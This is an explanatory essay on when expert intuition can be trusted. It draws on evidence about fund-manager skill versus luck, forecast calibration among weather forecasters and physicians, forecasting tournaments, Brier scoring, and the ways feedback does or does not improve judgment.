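This argument applies only to public information that people can trade on cheaply. It also can't always hold, because somebody has to do the research and the buying that correct the price, and they would stop if it never paid. We would expect small profits to remain for whoever interprets the news first or best, so competition is a good reason to expect validity to be low but not zero.

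### Why managers learn so little from their results

When any edge is small, luck produces most of the impressive records. Suppose 1,000 managers each have an even chance of beating the market every year. The number who beat it five years running will be about

$$1000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 31$$

and about one will do so ten years running.

Now suppose that one manager has real skill and adds 2% a year on average, with yearly results that vary around this by a standard deviation of 6%. To separate this from luck, a statistician would divide the average by its standard error, which gives the t-statistic. After *T* years, we would expect it to be

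$$t = \frac{2}{6/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{3}$$

A common threshold for ruling out luck is a t-statistic of 2. The manager's expected t-statistic takes 36 years to reach that level, and even then the manager has only about an even chance of passing.

Checking results more often does not help. This manager will beat the market on only about 51% of trading days, because daily results are nearly all noise. Although a year has about 250 trading days, 36 years of daily results give the same t-statistic as 36 annual results.

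Picking managers with long winning streaks helps less than it seems to. A skilled manager who beats the market in about 63% of years has about a 10% chance of doing so five years in a row, compared with 3% for a manager with no skill. If 50 of 1,000 managers are this good, about 5 of them will beat the market five years in a row, and so will about 30 of the other 950. An investor who chooses one of these winners has about a one in seven chance of getting a skilled manager.

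### Kahneman's investment advisers

Kahneman tested for skill at a firm that advised very wealthy clients, and described the results in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The firm gave him the yearly investment results of about 25 advisers over eight years, which it used to set their bonuses. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to rank highly each year. Kahneman correlated the rankings for every pair of years, and the 28 correlations averaged 0.01. He told the executives that they were rewarding luck as if it were skill. They did not seem to disbelieve him, but he had no doubt that the firm carried on as before.

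How much skill could such a result hide? If advisers' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of *s*, and luck varies with a standard deviation of σ, the expected correlation between two years is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The expected correlation is 0.10 if *s* = 2% and σ = 6%, but only about 0.03 if *s* = 1%. The average of 28 correlations among 25 people has a standard error of about 0.04, so Kahneman's result is fairly good evidence against the larger differences in skill but can't rule out the smaller ones. An extra 1% a year would still leave a client about 22% richer after 20 years.

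### What the scorecards show

Far more data exist on mutual funds, which pool the money of many investors. S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly compares active funds, whose managers choose their investments, with its own market indexes. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio) reports that 67% of funds investing in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Measuring the Managers* (2026) reports that there were only three years out of 25 in which most of these funds beat the index.

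Fees explain only part of this. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, give results for the ten years to December 2025:

| US mutual funds | Behind the index after fees | Behind before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 86% | 78% |
| Small companies | 76% | 56% |

The two columns cover different numbers of funds (937 and 605 for large companies), so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what fees cost.

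These percentages do not prove that most managers pick stocks worse than chance. If a few huge companies produce much of the market's growth, most funds that hold less of them will fall behind the market, even if they pick stocks at random.

S&P's method also makes active funds look worse in some ways. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) describes a study by Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley, which the association's Active Managers Council supported. The study changed three things:

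- S&P counts every fund that closes as having underperformed, while the study used the fund's results up to its closure.
- S&P's main figures give every fund equal weight, while the study weighted funds by their assets.
- S&P compares funds with an index, which has no costs, while the study compared them with real index funds.

The study found that 43% of the money in US share funds did better than the alternative over the five years to 2024, compared with 15% in S&P's figures. Even the higher figure is less than half. Both sides have a commercial interest, since S&P earns money from its indexes and the association represents investment advisers. Weighting by assets measures how the average dollar did, which is useful for investors but less so for judging how many managers are skilled.

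S&P's data on accounts for large institutions allow a rough check on whether closures explain the shortfall. Of the accounts invested in large companies, only 63% survived the ten years, and about 18% of the original accounts beat the index before fees. Even if S&P counted every closed account as a failure, about 28% of the survivors beat the index, so closures can't explain most of the shortfall.

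Most managers still fall short when compared with real index funds instead of the index. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* reports the research firm Morningstar's finding that, over ten years, only 10.5% of funds holding a broad mix of large companies survived and beat their passive rivals. Among funds specialising in fast-growing large companies, 5% did.

### Do the winners keep winning?

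Although most managers lose, a few could still win through skill. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues looked for such managers by following the funds that ranked in the top half of their category in 2021. If rankings were random, 6.25% of these funds would stay in the top half in each of the next four years. Among large-company funds, 4.5% did.

Ganti and colleagues treat this as evidence that success comes from luck. But the percentages correspond to 15 of 334 funds, when chance would give about 21 (6.25%), and a gap of six is well within random variation. The other categories of US share funds were slightly above 6.25%, with small-company funds highest at 9.8%.

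The pattern looks very different over three years. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice what chance would produce. This could be skill, but funds that favour the same kinds of company tend to do well or badly together, sometimes for several years.

The scorecard gives good reason to suspect the second explanation. Of the large-company funds that ranked in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% ranked in the top quarter for 2023–2025, while only 6% of the funds in the top quarter stayed there. The managers' relative skill is unlikely to have reversed at the end of 2022. More plausibly, the market stopped rewarding one kind of share and began rewarding another.

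The longest comparison, between consecutive five-year periods, also needs care. Ganti and colleagues say that half of the winners should win again if performance is random, and that funds fell well short of this. Among large-company funds, 40% did so, but a quarter of the earlier winners had closed, merged or changed their style, so they could not appear in either half of the later ranking. Of those that remained, 53% won again. The corresponding figure for small-company funds is only 20%, which again looks more like a change in the market than a loss of skill.

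European funds were more consistent. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard* found that, over every period it covered, significantly more of them kept winning than chance would predict. It suggests that share-market trends may partly explain this. Rankings alone don't show whether a manager is skilled or just happens to favour the right kind of company, so economists adjust for the kinds of share each fund holds.

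### Luck and skill across thousands of funds

Economists can estimate how much skill exists without knowing which managers have it. As the economist Cochrane explains, luck alone should make funds' average returns differ by a predictable amount. If yearly results vary by 6%, ten-year averages should have a standard deviation of 6/√10, or about 1.9%. Suppose that the real averages have a standard deviation of 2.2%. Because variances add, the standard deviation of true skill would be

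$$\sqrt{2.2^2 - 1.9^2} \approx 1.1\%$$

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used a more careful version of this method on US funds' returns from 1984 to 2006. It works as follows:

1. They estimated each fund's alpha, the average return left over after allowing for how much it depended on the whole market, on small companies and on shares that were cheap relative to the company's accounts.
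2. They subtracted each fund's alpha from its returns, which gave them a set of imaginary funds with no skill but realistic luck.
3. They drew months at random from this history, keeping all the funds' returns for a month together because funds often rise and fall at the same time.
4. They calculated alphas from many of these simulated histories and compared them with the real ones.

Few funds seemed to have enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added back the funds' published expenses, they found evidence of both unusually good and bad managers. Active funds as a group held close to the whole market, so their investors trailed the market by roughly the cost of active management.

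Fama and French use an argument they call equilibrium accounting to explain why active investors must, on average, trail the market after costs. Passive investors hold a slice of the whole market and earn its return before costs. Active investors together hold everything else, so before costs they must earn the market return too. One active investor can beat the market only if another falls behind it. Even if every manager became much better at analysing companies, their average return would not improve relative to the market.

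Other researchers found more skill. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) describe a study by Kosowski and colleagues of 1,788 US funds between 1975 and 2002. Luck alone should have given about nine of them an alpha of 10% a year over five years, but 29 achieved it.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, re-examined both methods. They found that Fama and French's test can miss funds that produce large returns through skill, while Kosowski and colleagues' test too often detects skill when none exists. So Fama and French's failure to find many skilled managers after costs is weaker evidence against skill than it first appears.

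### Skill that investors never receive

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, argue that percentage returns are the wrong measure of a manager's skill. They instead measure the money a manager extracts from the market, calculated as the fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, multiplied by the fund's size. Their study covered more than 6,000 funds from 1975 to 2011, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Research Spotlight* (2019). The average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year, and large differences between funds lasted for as long as ten years.

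Stock-pickers can have skill even if past winners do not go on to give their investors better returns. Suppose a manager can make $5 million a year more than the market by finding underpriced shares, and charges a 1% fee. She starts with $100 million, so her investors earn 5% above the market before fees and 4% after. Other investors notice and give her more money, but she has no more good ideas than before, and buying more of the same shares would push up their prices. By the time her fund reaches $500 million, her advantage has shrunk to 1%, all of which goes in fees.

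| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Money extracted each year | $5 million | $1 million |
| Size of fund after money flows in | $500 million | $100 million |
| Return above the market before fees | 1% | 1% |
| Return above the market after fees | 0% | 0% |

These managers would rank equally by returns, although one extracts five times as much money as the other. Investors have competed away the benefit of hiring the better manager, just as traders compete away the value of a public cue. Consistent with this, Berk and van Binsbergen find that investors give more money to better funds, and that differences in skill show up mainly in funds' size. They also find that a fund's current fee income is strongly related to its later performance.

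The explanation does not fit all the evidence. In the example, investors end up with the market return, but Fama and French found that investors in active funds as a group earned less. Many must have kept their money in funds that were too big for their managers' abilities, or whose managers had no skill.

The average of $3.2 million is also not typical of the funds, because a few enormous funds can dominate an average in dollars. It seems sensitive to the details of the analysis too, since Berk and van Binsbergen reported about $2 million in a 2013 draft. But differences lasting ten years are hard to explain as luck, so they are the best evidence that some funds have skill.

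### Good at buying, bad at selling

A fund's total return reflects thousands of decisions, and a manager may be good at some and bad at others. In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2023) examined buying and selling separately, using daily records of the holdings and trades of institutional investors whose portfolios averaged $573 million.

For each sale, the researchers asked what would have happened if the manager had sold another share from the same portfolio at random. Suppose a manager sells a share that rises 9% over the following year, while the other shares in the portfolio rise 7% on average. Selling one of the others at random would have been better by 2 percentage points on average. The researchers judged purchases similarly, by comparing each new share with the shares the manager already owned.

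The managers showed clear skill in buying, but their sales did substantially worse than random ones. This is surprising because buying and selling seem to require the same ability to judge how a share will do compared with the alternatives.

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think that managers put most of their attention into finding shares to buy, and treat selling largely as a way to raise cash. When selling, managers tended to choose shares whose prices had recently risen or fallen the most. These shares stand out on a list of holdings, but that is not a good reason to sell them. Managers did not show this pattern when buying. Sales made on days when companies announced their earnings turned out better, perhaps because the news led managers to think harder about shares they owned.

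Feedback may contribute as well. A manager's reports show the gains and losses of every share in the portfolio, but not how a share performs after it is sold. Its price is still public, but managers may rarely see how it did against the shares they kept, because somebody has to decide to look it up and make the comparison.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because managers both think less about selling and hear less about the results. Nobody randomly assigned managers to pay more attention or to receive reports on the shares they had sold. Earnings days bring new information as well as more attention from managers. Some sales are made for reasons other than raising returns, such as reducing risk, so a sale that did worse than a random one was not always a mistake. The managers may also be unrepresentative, because the data came from a company that analyses portfolios for its clients.

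### How close to zero is the validity?

Kahneman and Klein conclude that predicting the value of individual stocks is, to a good approximation, a zero-validity task. The evidence on buying and selling shows that this is only an approximation. If no cue were connected with later returns, managers could not consistently buy better than random or sell worse than random. Even consistently bad choices depend on some pattern in the market. Someone who knew which shares these managers were about to sell could, before costs, have profited by buying them.

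However, a cue can be useful to a large fund and still be too weak for a person to learn from. Suppose a cue has a correlation of 0.05 with later returns. Assuming a normal distribution, someone who used it to pick the better of two shares would be right about 51.6% of the time. By the same rule of thumb as before, an observer would need about (2/0.05)² = 1,600 independent cases to notice the connection, and other traders might find it first. A fund that applied the cue consistently to hundreds of shares could make millions of dollars from it.

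Kahneman and Klein's claim is therefore too strong to describe everything professional investors do, but it is a good guide to how far to trust a hunch about a share. Even the evidence of skill in buying does little to support such hunches, because a purchase may depend on months of research by several analysts, and none of these studies separates that research from the manager's intuition.

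## Does better feedback make judgment better?

Prompt feedback is not enough when the cues are very weak. A fund manager can look up how any share performed, but years of doing so do not make the manager's hunches about shares reliable. To see whether feedback helps when the cues are better, researchers often look at calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

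### Weather forecasters and physicians

In 1965, the US National Weather Service began giving the public probabilities of rain. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could state reliable probabilities for both. Larrick and Feiler give the best-known figure from this research, that it rained 90% of the time when forecasters predicted a 90% chance of rain. In many other kinds of prediction, people who are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time.

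Physicians at an outpatient clinic did much worse. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) found that the physicians overestimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. A popular book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* says that when doctors put the probability at 90%, only about 15% of the patients had the disease. This figure is second-hand, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the error.

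The physicians reasoned better than they estimated probabilities. They recognised that some symptoms were more informative than others and seemed to use base rates correctly. Someone can be good at judging which of two patients is more likely to be ill and still give both a probability that is far too high.

Feedback is an obvious explanation for the contrast, as Hogarth's comparison of forecasters and emergency physicians suggests. Physicians' own decisions also affect what they find out. Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray for patients they thought more likely to have pneumonia. So in everyday practice, they would learn least about the patients they thought were well.

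But this gap in their knowledge does not explain the error at 90%. Those are the patients whom physicians would be most likely to X-ray, so a physician who kept count could have noticed that most of them did not have pneumonia. Other differences between the two jobs probably matter too:

- Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than treating someone unnecessarily, so a physician may say "90%" to mean that a patient needs treatment. Most of the physicians seemed to have a threshold above which they acted as though the patient had the disease, and these thresholds varied widely.
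- Weather forecasters state probabilities as part of their job, and they can consult statistical forecasts before doing so.
- If few patients have a disease, there is much more room to overestimate its probability than to underestimate it.

Physicians are better calibrated on some questions than on others. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* compared four groups of physicians and found all of them reasonably well calibrated about which patients would survive. The most experienced did better overall, and the groups differed mainly in how well their probabilities distinguished survivors from those who died. This fits the idea that feedback helps, because physicians in intensive care usually learn soon whether a patient survived, and that outcome is hard to misinterpret. However, predicting survival is also a different task from judging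 whether someone has pneumonia.

Weather forecasters can be badly calibrated when asked for an unfamiliar kind of probability. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) studied four Denver forecasters with an average of 26 years' experience. Two of them gave ranges, as wide as they liked, that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's highest or lowest temperature. The temperature fell inside these ranges about as often as they expected.

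The other two had to use ranges of 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit and state how likely the temperature was to fall inside. Their probabilities were considerably too high on average. All four worked in the same office and could find out the temperature equally quickly, so the speed of feedback cannot explain the difference. With only two people in each group, the difference could be due to the individuals, but choosing a range may also be easier than choosing a probability.

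### Why knowing earlier outcomes should help

There is a mathematical reason to expect feedback to improve calibration. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about coherent Bayesians, people whose probabilities never contradict one another and who update them correctly. Such a person always expects to be well calibrated if she knows the outcome of every earlier case before judging the next. Without this knowledge, she may expect to be badly calibrated even though she has reasoned perfectly.

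Imagine a physician who knows that one of two strains of a virus is in town, and thinks them equally likely. One infects 20% of the people exposed to it, and the other 80%. She has 100 exposed patients and gives each a 50% chance of infection, which is correct given what she knows. But she knows that either about 20 or about 80 of them will be infected, so the proportion will almost certainly be far from 50%.

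Now suppose she gets the test results one at a time, and four of the first five patients are infected. The odds are then

$$\frac{0.8^4 \times 0.2}{0.2^4 \times 0.8} = 64$$

to 1 that it is the more infectious strain, and she should give the next patient a probability of about 79%. After a few more results, her probabilities will be close to the true rate.

The theorem is about what an ideal reasoner would expect, but real people can receive the results and carry on as before, as Kahneman did with the officer candidates.

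### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one. A second forecaster might say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest. If it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, she is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

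The Brier score takes account of both calibration and this ability to distinguish between cases. For yes-or-no events it is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where *f* is the stated probability, *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and *n* is the number of forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. (Some researchers also add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score.) The forecaster who says "30%" every day scores 0.21, and the second forecaster scores 0.09.

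Under the rule, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a government will lose a vote scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it loses and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it wins.

If she believes the chance is 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she said 100% to sound more certain, or 60% to play safe, her expected score would rise to 0.20, which is worse. Her expected score is best when she states her true belief. A forecaster who exaggerates may get lucky on a particular question, but will score worse over many questions.

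### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

For a long time, political forecasting seemed to show that expertise could be worthless. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes Tetlock's 2005 study, which ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could see how the forecasts turned out. Participants rated three possible outcomes of a political or economic event on a scale from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. A typical question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. An expert who gave ratings of 7, 2 and 1 was in effect stating probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

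The experts were persistently overconfident, and people forecasting outside their field were as accurate as those who claimed expertise in the subject. Kahneman and Klein inferred from these results that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, point to another possible explanation. Tetlock's experts had no incentive to be accurate, no training in using probabilities and little practice. Perhaps most importantly, they did not get timely and unambiguous feedback. Improving these conditions should help people do better if the conditions were to blame, but not if the task is impossible.

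The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency that funds intelligence research, created much better conditions by running a forecasting tournament. Five research groups had to submit daily probabilities for hundreds of world events, and the agency judged the groups by their Brier scores. Moore, Tetlock and their colleagues ran one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. After two years, its forecasts were so much more accurate than the other groups' that the agency stopped funding the other four.

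Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions for the project. Their confidence was only about 3 percentage points higher than their accuracy, roughly like being 78% sure on average and right 75% of the time. The gap was larger for their most confident forecasts.

The researchers also gave some forecasters training and had some work in teams, which allowed them to measure the effects of each. The training took about an hour and covered four things:

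1. Consider how often similar events have happened in similar circumstances.
2. Average several opinions, including several of your own.
3. Use mathematical or statistical models where they are appropriate.
4. Watch out for common biases, including both overconfidence and excessive caution.

One hour of training halved forecasters' overconfidence over the following year. Teams shared forecasts and comments on a website without meeting in person, and their forecasts were more accurate. Together, training and teamwork reduced overconfidence to about 1 percentage point.

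Forecasts also became more accurate as new information arrived, and confidence rose at about the same rate. The gain in accuracy reflects the events getting closer, and does not necessarily mean that the forecasters' judgment was improving with practice. Some of the gain may have required very little insight. In the last week of June, with no sign of trouble, almost anyone can predict whether a leader will resign by the end of the month.

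### What the tournament changes

The tournament is good evidence against the idea that political events are unpredictable in general. If nobody could know anything useful about them, sharing information in a team would not have made forecasts more accurate. The large gap between the Good Judgment Project and the other groups also suggests that the events were partly predictable, but this evidence is slightly weaker, because a group can improve its Brier score just by being less overconfident, even if it knows no more than its rivals.

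But Kahneman and Klein's claim was about long-term forecasts, and each of the tournament's forecasting years lasted about nine months. Success over such periods is little evidence that people can forecast events 20 years away. Opinion polls may already show the causes of next month's election result, but the people who will decide an election in 20 years may not have entered politics yet. So the tournament doesn't show whether Tetlock's experts failed at their longer forecasts because the task was impossible or because they worked under poor conditions.

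The tournament also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from feedback. Moore and colleagues varied only training and teamwork, so they had no comparable group that forecast without being scored. They also chose their recruiting methods, incentives and question formats to get the best forecasts they could, so a comparison with Tetlock's earlier experts can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of the other changes. Forecasters were paid only if they stayed for the whole year and made at least 25 forecasts. If people with poor scores were more likely to drop out, those who remained would have looked better than the original group.

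Some of the benefit of feedback may come from expecting it, which could make people more careful about claiming to be 95% sure. Larrick and Feiler cite research by Armor and Sackett, who found that people can greatly overestimate their own performance when they expect no feedback, but become more realistic when they expect immediate and accurate feedback.

### Speed, noise and richness

Feedback can be better in three separate ways. It can be faster, so that people learn the result while they still remember why they made the judgment. It can be less noisy, so that the result depends less on luck. It can also be richer, with more information about what to do differently.

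A weather forecaster soon finds out whether it rained, but a single wet day is noisy evidence of whether her 30% forecast was a good one. She also doesn't learn from it whether she misjudged the wind or the air pressure.

Noise alone can prevent people from noticing a small error. Consider a forecaster who says 83% about events that happen 80% of the time. Before the difference of 3 points is twice its standard error, she needs about

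$$n = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 711$$

separate results. If she said 95%, she would need only about 28. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters had a maximum of 344 questions over three years, so none of them could have reliably detected an average overconfidence of 3 points from their own record. The training worked better than their own results could have done because it told them directly about a mistake that people tend to make.

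Feedback about how cues relate to the outcome is also richer than the outcome alone. In the laboratory studies of cue learning, this information helped people, but there was no clear evidence that outcomes alone did. A nurse who raises a false alarm about an infant finds out that she was wrong. If someone also tells her that she is giving too much weight to the infant's colour and too little to its feeding, she knows what to change.

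Someone has to know how much weight each cue deserves before they can teach it, and finding out usually takes a large set of records with reliable outcomes. A hospital with such records could also use them to build a formula instead of teaching nurses. Teaching makes most sense when only a person at the bedside would notice the cues.

### Learning from simulations

People can also get experience from a computer much faster than from life. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which Hogarth and Soyer gave participants probability problems that people usually get wrong. Participants watched a simulation produce one outcome after another instead of having to calculate the answer. Their answers were quite accurate, and they felt confident in them.

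A medical test illustrates how this could work. Suppose 2% of people have a disease, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. Among 1,000 people, 18 of the positive results will be correct and 98 will be false alarms, so someone who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of being ill. People can easily mistake the test's 90% detection rate for this chance. In a simulation, a person could see 100 patients with positive results in a few minutes and notice that only about one in six was ill.

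Simulation speeds up feedback and reduces the effect of noise by providing many cases. Hogarth and colleagues see it as a way to create a kind environment deliberately, and they cite other researchers who have used simulations to help people understand financial decisions and climate change.

A weakness of simulation is that the programmer has to know the relevant probabilities already. If the simulated disease is ten times as common as the real one, users will quickly become confident in the wrong answer, and nothing in the simulation will reveal the error. Someone who answers correctly after watching a simulation also may not have learned to solve the next problem without one.

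### Practising on known cases

A trainee who studies old cases with known diagnoses can see in an afternoon cases that might take months to come across in a clinic. Larrick and Feiler recommend studying rare cases in detail for this reason, and compare it to pilots practising for emergencies in flight simulators. If the recorded diagnoses are reliable, they are also less noisy feedback than a patient's later health, which depends partly on treatment.

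However, trainees can learn something false from a collection of cases even if every diagnosis in it is correct. In an invented example, half of the X-rays in a training collection show cancer, so that trainees see plenty of it. A certain shadow appears in 40% of the patients with cancer and 10% of the healthy patients.

| | Share with cancer | Of those with the shadow, share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
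| **Training collection** | 50% | 80% |
| **Screening clinic** | 1% | 4% |

A trainee would correctly learn that the shadow is a sign of cancer, but if she applied the 80% figure in the screening clinic, she would overestimate the risk twentyfold. This is a wicked environment by the 2015 definition. Making the collection realistic would correct her estimate, but she would then see only one cancer in every 100 images and have few to learn from. It may be better to keep the extra cancers and teach her separately how rare they are in the clinic.

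Teachers can also provide rich feedback. During medical rounds, students apply what they have read to real patients, and an experienced doctor can correct them immediately. This is faster than waiting for the patient's outcome, but the feedback is the doctor's opinion and only as accurate as the doctor. Larrick and Feiler point out that doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries. A student at that time could have received prompt, detailed correction from a respected teacher and become better at a harmful treatment.

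### Does the improvement carry over?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether calibration training improves people's judgment on tasks other than the one they practised. Moore and colleagues describe the training as 45 minutes of instruction followed by 22 one-hour sessions. Participants learned to give better probabilities, and they improved modestly at several related tasks but not at all at two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern, so most of the extra hours may have been unnecessary. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

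The Good Judgment Project's training seems to have carried over better. It reduced overconfidence for a year on questions about many different real events. One likely reason is that it taught general methods, such as looking up how often similar things have happened, which people can use for an election or a trade dispute. But forecasting in a tournament is quite different from ordinary work in an intelligence agency, where analysts have to decide which questions to ask and may never have their forecasts scored.

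Training does not always compensate for missing feedback, either. Larrick and Feiler describe research on shop managers who estimate demand from past sales. When a shop sells out, its sales figures leave out any further demand, which is another case of censoring. People in this situation underestimated average demand even when they had learned the basic principles of managing stock and could earn money by being accurate. Recording how many customers asked for the item after it sold out would probably help more.

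### When better feedback stops helping

All these methods help people learn regularities that already exist. In the lens model example, the judge's accuracy on the noisy task was 0.22, and the best weights would have given 0.30. Even perfect feedback could therefore add only 0.08 unless somebody found a new cue.

In sport, even very good feedback doesn't always make judgment reliable. Larrick and Feiler explain that experts can accurately estimate the point spread of an American football game, the number of points by which one team should beat the other, but cannot reliably predict which teams will do better than the spread. The same experts make both predictions, and everyone sees the final score within hours. The second prediction is harder because the spread, like a share price, already reflects most of what anyone knows.

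## How can one tell whether a particular intuition deserves trust?

Whether we should trust American football experts depends on the task. They estimate the point spread accurately but cannot reliably say which team will beat it. In another example, from Larrick and Feiler, players whom professional teams choose early in the annual draft tend to have better careers, so the teams' scouts know something that novices do not. But no team chooses reliably better than its rivals, because they all employ good scouts, so a scout's hunch about a player deserves more trust than a fan's but no more than another scout's.

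### Why a job title is a poor guide

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found serious flaws. Cognitive scientists had mainly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter does not change, and found experts impressive. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists:

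| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

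Shanteau then looked for features of the tasks that might explain the difference. He associated good performance with tasks in which experts judge things rather than behaviour, and those things stay the same. The problems in these tasks are fairly predictable, recur often and can be divided into smaller parts. Feedback, objective analysis and decision aids are available, experts agree about what they are looking at, and people expect some errors. He associated poor performance with the opposite features, such as unique problems and subjective analysis.

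These features are plausible, but Shanteau looked for them when he already knew which occupations did well. With so many possible features and only about 20 occupations, some would probably fit by chance. Test pilots fit badly, since an aircraft in flight is not static. Some features may also result from expertise rather than cause it, because a field whose members understand their work is more likely to develop decision aids. A better test would rate a new set of occupations on these features before anyone measured how well their members perform.

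Kahneman and Klein call the mixture of skills in the table's last row fractionated expertise, and they believe it is the norm. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Feedback could explain this, because customers usually pay or fail to pay within months, whereas an auditor who misses a well-hidden fraud may never find out. However, Kahneman and Klein's source for the example is a personal communication from Shanteau, so it illustrates the idea without measuring the difference.

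Weather forecasters also have uneven skills. They predict temperature and rain better than hail. The same may be true of scientists who assess research funding applications. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, found that evaluators' ability to predict how research would turn out depended on their expertise in the proposal's field.

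According to Kahneman and Klein, both professionals and the people watching them find it hard to see where the professionals' expertise ends. Klein has found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to make judgments outside their field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors. Kahneman was more concerned with people who know a great deal about a company or a patient and use that knowledge to make judgments it can't support.

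### Questions for an outsider

Hogarth's *Educating Intuition* includes a list of questions for people who want to assess their own intuitions, which Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* reproduces. They cover the person's track record, the role of luck, and whether feedback was clear, prompt and free of self-fulfilling prophecies. An outsider who knows little about the subject can ask similar questions about someone else:

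1. What outcome would show that the judgment was wrong?
2. How often does the judge see that outcome, and how soon?
3. Which cases does the judge never hear about again?
4. Does the judgment change the outcome?
5. Does today's case resemble the ones the judge learned from?

An emergency physician, for example, might answer these questions for two of her tasks: guessing whether a wrist is broken before she sees the X-ray, and deciding whether a patient with chest pain can safely go home.

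| | Broken wrist | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome that shows an error** | The X-ray contradicts her guess | The patient has a heart attack in the next month |
| **How often and how soon she sees it** | Several times a week, within an hour | Rarely, and often by chance |
| **Cases she never hears about** | The few wrists that she does not X-ray | Patients who go to another hospital or die at home |
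| **Effect of her judgment** | None, because the bone is already broken or intact | Large, because patients she admits get treatment that may prevent a heart attack |
| **Resemblance to past cases** | Good for adults, poor for children if she has rarely treated them | Poor for patients with unusual symptoms |

Suppose she sends 500 patients with chest pain home in a year. Ten of them have a heart attack within a month, but she hears about only one. She thinks she was wrong once in 500 cases, when she was wrong once in 50. A colleague who made twice as many mistakes would hear about two, and that difference is too small to show either of them who judges better. She may feel equally sure about wrists and chests, but only her experience with wrists gives us much reason to trust her.

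The hospital could telephone every patient after a month and report the results to her. This would show her the mistakes she is now missing, though not what would have happened to the patients she admitted if she had not admitted them.

The hardest question to answer can be whether a new case really resembles past ones, because it may look familiar but have different causes. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts are especially prone to being misled by this familiarity, though the paper is theoretical and has no new data.

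Even with good answers to all five questions, an intuition may be inaccurate, because the available cues may predict very little, as in stock-picking.

### Does the theory explain failure in a circle?

We need evidence of a task's validity that does not come from the experts whose performance we are trying to explain. If we conclude that the cues are good whenever experts succeed and that the task is unpredictable whenever they fail, no result could count against the theory that their performance depends on validity.

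A task can be more predictable than the experts' results suggest. If a formula predicts new cases well, the cues contain useful information, even if no professional uses it. The same is true if people's judgment improves when they get better feedback on the same task.

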